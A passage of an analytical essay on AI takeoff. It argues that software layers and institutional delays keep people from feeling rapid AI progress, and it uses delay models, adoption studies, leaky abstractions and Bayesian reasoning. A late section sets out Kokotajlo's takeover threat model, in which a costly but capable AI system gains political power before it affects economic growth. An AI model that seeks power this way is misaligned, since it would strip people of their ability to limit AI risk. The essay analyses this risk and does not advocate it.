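| 6 weeks | 16 | 0.90 | 18 times |
| None | Infinite | 1.00 | Infinite |

When the frontier reaches infinity, felt capability is at the level the frontier had two years earlier. Felt capability grows by 34% in the first year and 68% in the second, which people might notice but would hardly call an explosion. A longer or shorter time constant would change the numbers but not the outcome, because the frontier eventually makes more progress during any fixed delay, however short, than in all the time before it.

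Real progress can't reach infinity, so suppose it stops at 1,000 times the frontier's starting level. Felt capability then rises from 1 to nearly 4 within three months, to about 16 within six, and to more than 80 within a year. The layers have passed on only about 8% of the final gain by then, but the gain is so large that people would still go from a year in which felt capability grew 68% to one in which it grew more than eightyfold.

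This weakens one reason to find continuous progress reassuring. *Continuity Assumptions* argues that if progress is continuous, things should get weird before they get extremely weird, including in politics and in people's lives. In the table, the frontier is continuous until the last moment, but people feel very little of the weirdness in time to respond. Anyone who waits for daily life to change before responding adds the whole delay to their response time.

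### Would the delays shrink or grow?

During a takeoff, the time constant might fall from a year to a month if AI took over most of the programming, paperwork and training involved in adopting it. With capability doubling every 3.6 months, the gap between the frontier and felt capability would then settle at a factor of 1.7 instead of 36. If the whole change happened within a year, felt capability would grow about 200-fold in that year, with a tenfold gain from new progress multiplied by a gain of about twentyfold from the backlog.

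Some evidence suggests that agents need less adjustment than older technologies did. Lee, Cheon and Kim (2026), in *Who Delegates to AI?*, collected about 888,000 skill files from GitHub, which are written instructions that tell an agent how to do a particular job. They measured how closely the descriptions of these skills resembled nearly 18,000 descriptions of tasks that American workers do. Occupations whose tasks most closely matched the skills tended to be those where AI is technically able to do the work (a correlation of 0.56). The correlation with observed use of Claude was much weaker (0.26).

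Lee and colleagues suggest that a general agent adapts to the task, so people don't have to rearrange the task to suit it and can set up the agent in ordinary language. However, the files come from enthusiasts who publish their work, and the data don't show how often anyone uses a skill. The data also cover only one summer, so they can't show how long adoption takes. The pattern did not hold for the best-paid occupations that require a graduate degree, which had fewer matching skills than AI's availability would predict. Professionals in those jobs may be unable or unwilling to write down what they do.

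Rapid progress can also lengthen the delay. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a firm that can install an AI system now, run a small trial, or wait a year. An installed system captures only part of the next year's progress, because the firm has built its procedures around the old model.

Take an invented example in which installation costs $8 million and today's AI would earn the firm $10 million a year. Over two years, ignoring interest, the firm would gain:

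| | If next year's AI could earn $12 million | If next year's AI could earn $30 million |
|---|---|---|
| Install now and capture 30% of the improvement | $12.6 million | $18 million |
| Wait, then install | $4 million | $22 million |
| Install now and capture 90% of the improvement | $13.8 million | $30 million |

The firm should install the system at once if progress is slow but wait if progress is fast, unless it can easily swap in a better model later. Good abstraction layers inside the firm make that swap easier, so they would bring new capability to its staff sooner, whereas in the smoothing argument layers delay it.

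In Tewari's model, a firm also benefits from trials that teach it how to use AI before it commits. If many firms ran such trials, they would seem to outsiders to have barely adopted AI until they all installed it at around the same time.

Security gives firms another reason to wait. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) models a firm whose controls haven't kept up with AI's abilities. A more capable system can then do more damage when something goes wrong, so the firm may be right to keep its old one. In the model, a moderate upgrade is never the best choice, so if upgrading becomes worthwhile, the firm goes all the way to the new system and its staff experience a jump.

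Both results are theoretical, and neither measures how long real firms wait. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says experts disagree about whether the gap between capability and deployment will close quickly or persist. The gap could also persist for a while and then close quickly, if firms wait while AI is improving fast and then rush to catch up.

### AI that works like a remote employee

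Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, described such a rush in 2024 in "From GPT-4 to AGI", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*. Companies have to do a lot of tedious work to get value from a limited AI system, such as connecting it to their records, splitting jobs into pieces it can handle, and building checks for its mistakes. An AI that could do everything a remote employee does would need much less of this. It would read the company's documents, join the video calls, and use the same email and software as everyone else.

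Aschenbrenner expected this second kind of AI to arrive before companies had finished adapting to the first. Suppose a company needs three years to reorganise around today's models, and an AI that can work as an employee appears after two. If the company can put that AI to full use within three months, it gets the full benefit nine months before it would have finished adapting to the weaker models. He called this a "sonic boom", because a lot of economic value would arrive at once after years of modest gains.

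Abstraction can also speed up the change people feel when AI agents use ordinary programs. The stable interface that lets engineers replace the model also lets a company replace the person using the program with an agent. A payroll program works the same way whether a clerk or an agent fills in the form. Decades of work to make software easy for people have also made it easier to use for AI that can read a screen and click a button.

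Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, makes a similar argument about hiring. Skilled immigrants join an economy without anyone redesigning it for them, and companies hire new people all the time. An AI with human abilities would be even easier to bring in. It could read all of a company's messages and files in minutes, and a manager who was happy with one copy could start another without risking a bad hire.

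When Patel raised this on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026, Amodei answered that companies still have to sell AI to their customers, and that adoption is fast but not infinitely fast. Each man seems right about part of the delay. A capable agent could remove most of the technical work, but it couldn't make a cautious board approve the contract. The law also reserves some duties for people, so a hospital that can hire a licensed doctor in a month might need a new law before it could give an AI the same duties.

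The remote employee also has to be good at nearly everything the job involves. In late 2025, Patel thought that models still couldn't learn a job by doing it, and that it might take another five to ten years for them to learn this way as well as humans do. If this ability improves a little each year, companies will hand over jobs gradually, and Aschenbrenner's boom will be much quieter.

### Leaks and collapses

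An abstraction layer can also make a gradual change feel sudden by hiding it until the layer fails. The programmer Joel Spolsky wrote in *The Law of Leaky Abstractions* (Joel on Software, 2002) that "all non-trivial abstractions, to some degree, are leaky", meaning that layers sometimes fail and people have to deal with what they were supposed to hide.

His main example is sending data over the internet. The underlying network may lose packets, so a layer called TCP checks which have arrived and resends the missing ones. The user sees a complete web page and never learns about the losses. But TCP can't help if the cable breaks.

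Spolsky doesn't do this calculation, but a simplified version shows how a layer can hide trouble. If the network loses a share $q$ of packets at random, TCP has to send each one an average of $1/(1-q)$ times:

| Packets lost | Average number of attempts |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 |
| 50% | 2 |
| 90% | 10 |
| 99% | 100 |
| 100% | Never arrives |

Real connections degrade much sooner than this suggests, because TCP treats lost packets as a sign of congestion and sends data more slowly. But in the simplified version, losing a tenth of the packets adds only about 11% to the number of attempts, and losing half only doubles it. The network can deteriorate steadily for a long time with little effect, and then a small further decline makes the connection useless.

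Something similar could happen in a company that uses AI behind a familiar service. Suppose agents handle more and more of a bank's work, and human staff correct the agents' mistakes before customers see them. Customers notice nothing while the staff can keep up. Once the agents make more mistakes than the staff can correct, the backlog grows every day, and customers notice several years of change within a few weeks.

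Spolsky also observed that abstractions save people time working but not time learning. A programmer can work quickly with high-level tools until one of them leaks, and may then spend two weeks learning what it was hiding. Layers postpone this learning until something goes wrong, when people have to do it all at once. If people have used agents for years without understanding the agents' work, a leak during a takeoff could leave them with far more to learn than they could manage in two weeks.

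Rao expects a collapse of this kind in people's sense of what is normal. In his 2012 essay on Ribbonfarm, he wrote that familiar experience stretches to take in each new thing, rather than following real change at a distance, and can pop like an overfilled balloon. He thought this happens a couple of times in a lifetime. If he is right, the three-layer model understates the disruption, because its layers always catch up smoothly.

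Six years later, Rao's *When Business As Usual Ends* described the collapse as a sequence. His example was the political upheaval that began in 2016, which affected freelancers at once, then some government agencies, then the stock market, while most large companies carried on as usual. Each institution had its own smaller bubble of normality inside the bigger one, and the bubbles burst one after another.

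For AI, this would mean that a freelance illustrator notices the change years before a civil servant with a permanent contract. But Rao gives no way to measure how close a bubble is to bursting, so his idea can explain a collapse only after it happens. In 2018 he predicted, without setting a date, that a seventy-year-old management culture would collapse when business normality crashed.

### Effects that go around the layers

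Some of the most important effects of AI would reach people without passing through any software they use. Cyberattacks are the clearest case. A hospital may take years to approve a new AI system for its own staff, but an attacker can use the newest model available against the hospital's old computers. Patients then feel the effects of that model when their operations are cancelled. The layers that delay the hospital's own tools make this worse, because the hospital can end up defending itself with older AI than the attacker has.

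Scientific results can also bypass the layers of software. A mathematician can read an AI's proof and build on it without installing a new app. New drugs still have to go through trials, and new infrastructure has to be built, so a takeoff might transform mathematics within months but medicine only after years.

Military use depends even less on public adoption. A country's citizens might never use the AI that plans its air strikes, and the people under attack have no say in its adoption. Armies also have slow purchasing rules, but a war gives them a strong reason to ignore those rules.

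In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), Kokotajlo argued that such effects could be decisive before AI noticeably sped up economic growth. He was concerned with the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. An AI has to be cheaper than human workers before it can take over many of their jobs. But if a single very capable system costs $1 million a day to run, a government or political faction could afford the $365 million a year. Kokotajlo thought that such a system might gain political power while it was still far too expensive for routine work such as answering customers' emails.

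Kokotajlo's historical example is European colonialism. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world output was still roughly on its old trend, and growth didn't really pick up until around 1850. An observer who followed world output alone would have missed one of the largest transfers of power in history. Kokotajlo warns against relying heavily on this analogy, and it leaves out a great deal, but it shows that political upheaval can go on for a long time while the economy stays calm.

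In one of his scenarios, annual growth jumps from 3% to 300% without stopping at 30%, because inventions take several years to affect the economy and research explodes in the meantime. The three-layer model produces the same pattern if it follows a frontier that grows explosively.

People who never use AI could also feel the change through the economy. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) models a contraction that occurs if AI improves quickly, institutions adapt slowly and governments redistribute too little income. The contraction's depth and length depend on how quickly governments respond. In that case, the slowness of institutions causes damage rather than softening the change.

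### What a calm year is worth as evidence

All this makes ordinary life a poor instrument for detecting a takeoff. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that a fast takeoff has begun. Because of the layers, she expects daily life to seem calm in 70% of cases where it has begun, and in 95% of cases where it hasn't. She then looks around and finds that life is calm. Her estimate should fall to

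$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.7}{0.2 \times 0.7 + 0.8 \times 0.95} \approx 16\%$$

If there were no layers, and a takeoff had only a 10% chance of leaving life calm, the same observation would lower her estimate to under 3%. With layers, calm is only weak evidence against a takeoff. She also shouldn't lower her estimate again every month, because if delays kept life calm in May, they will probably do the same in June.

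Slow diffusion is also weak evidence about capability. Sarma and colleagues note that supporters of rapid diffusion don't see a lag as a sign of weak technology, since electricity also took decades to raise productivity. But Patel dismissed such explanations as "cope". He pointed out that knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year and that AI companies' revenue was about one ten-thousandth of that. He argued that if models could really do those workers' jobs, companies would be spending trillions on AI.

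If the value of AI rose in proportion to its capability, a four-year delay could explain a gap of that size. With capability growing tenfold a year, customers four years behind would be using AI 10,000 times less capable than the best. But they could buy much newer models than that, so Patel's argument is good evidence that AI in 2025 couldn't replace a typical office worker. It is much weaker evidence about narrower abilities, such as writing code or proving theorems, because these can become superhuman while a model still can't learn an ordinary job.

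AI research is one of those narrower fields, and AI companies can use their own new models for it immediately. The first months of a takeoff could therefore happen inside a few companies while everyone else was still getting used to the previous year's models.
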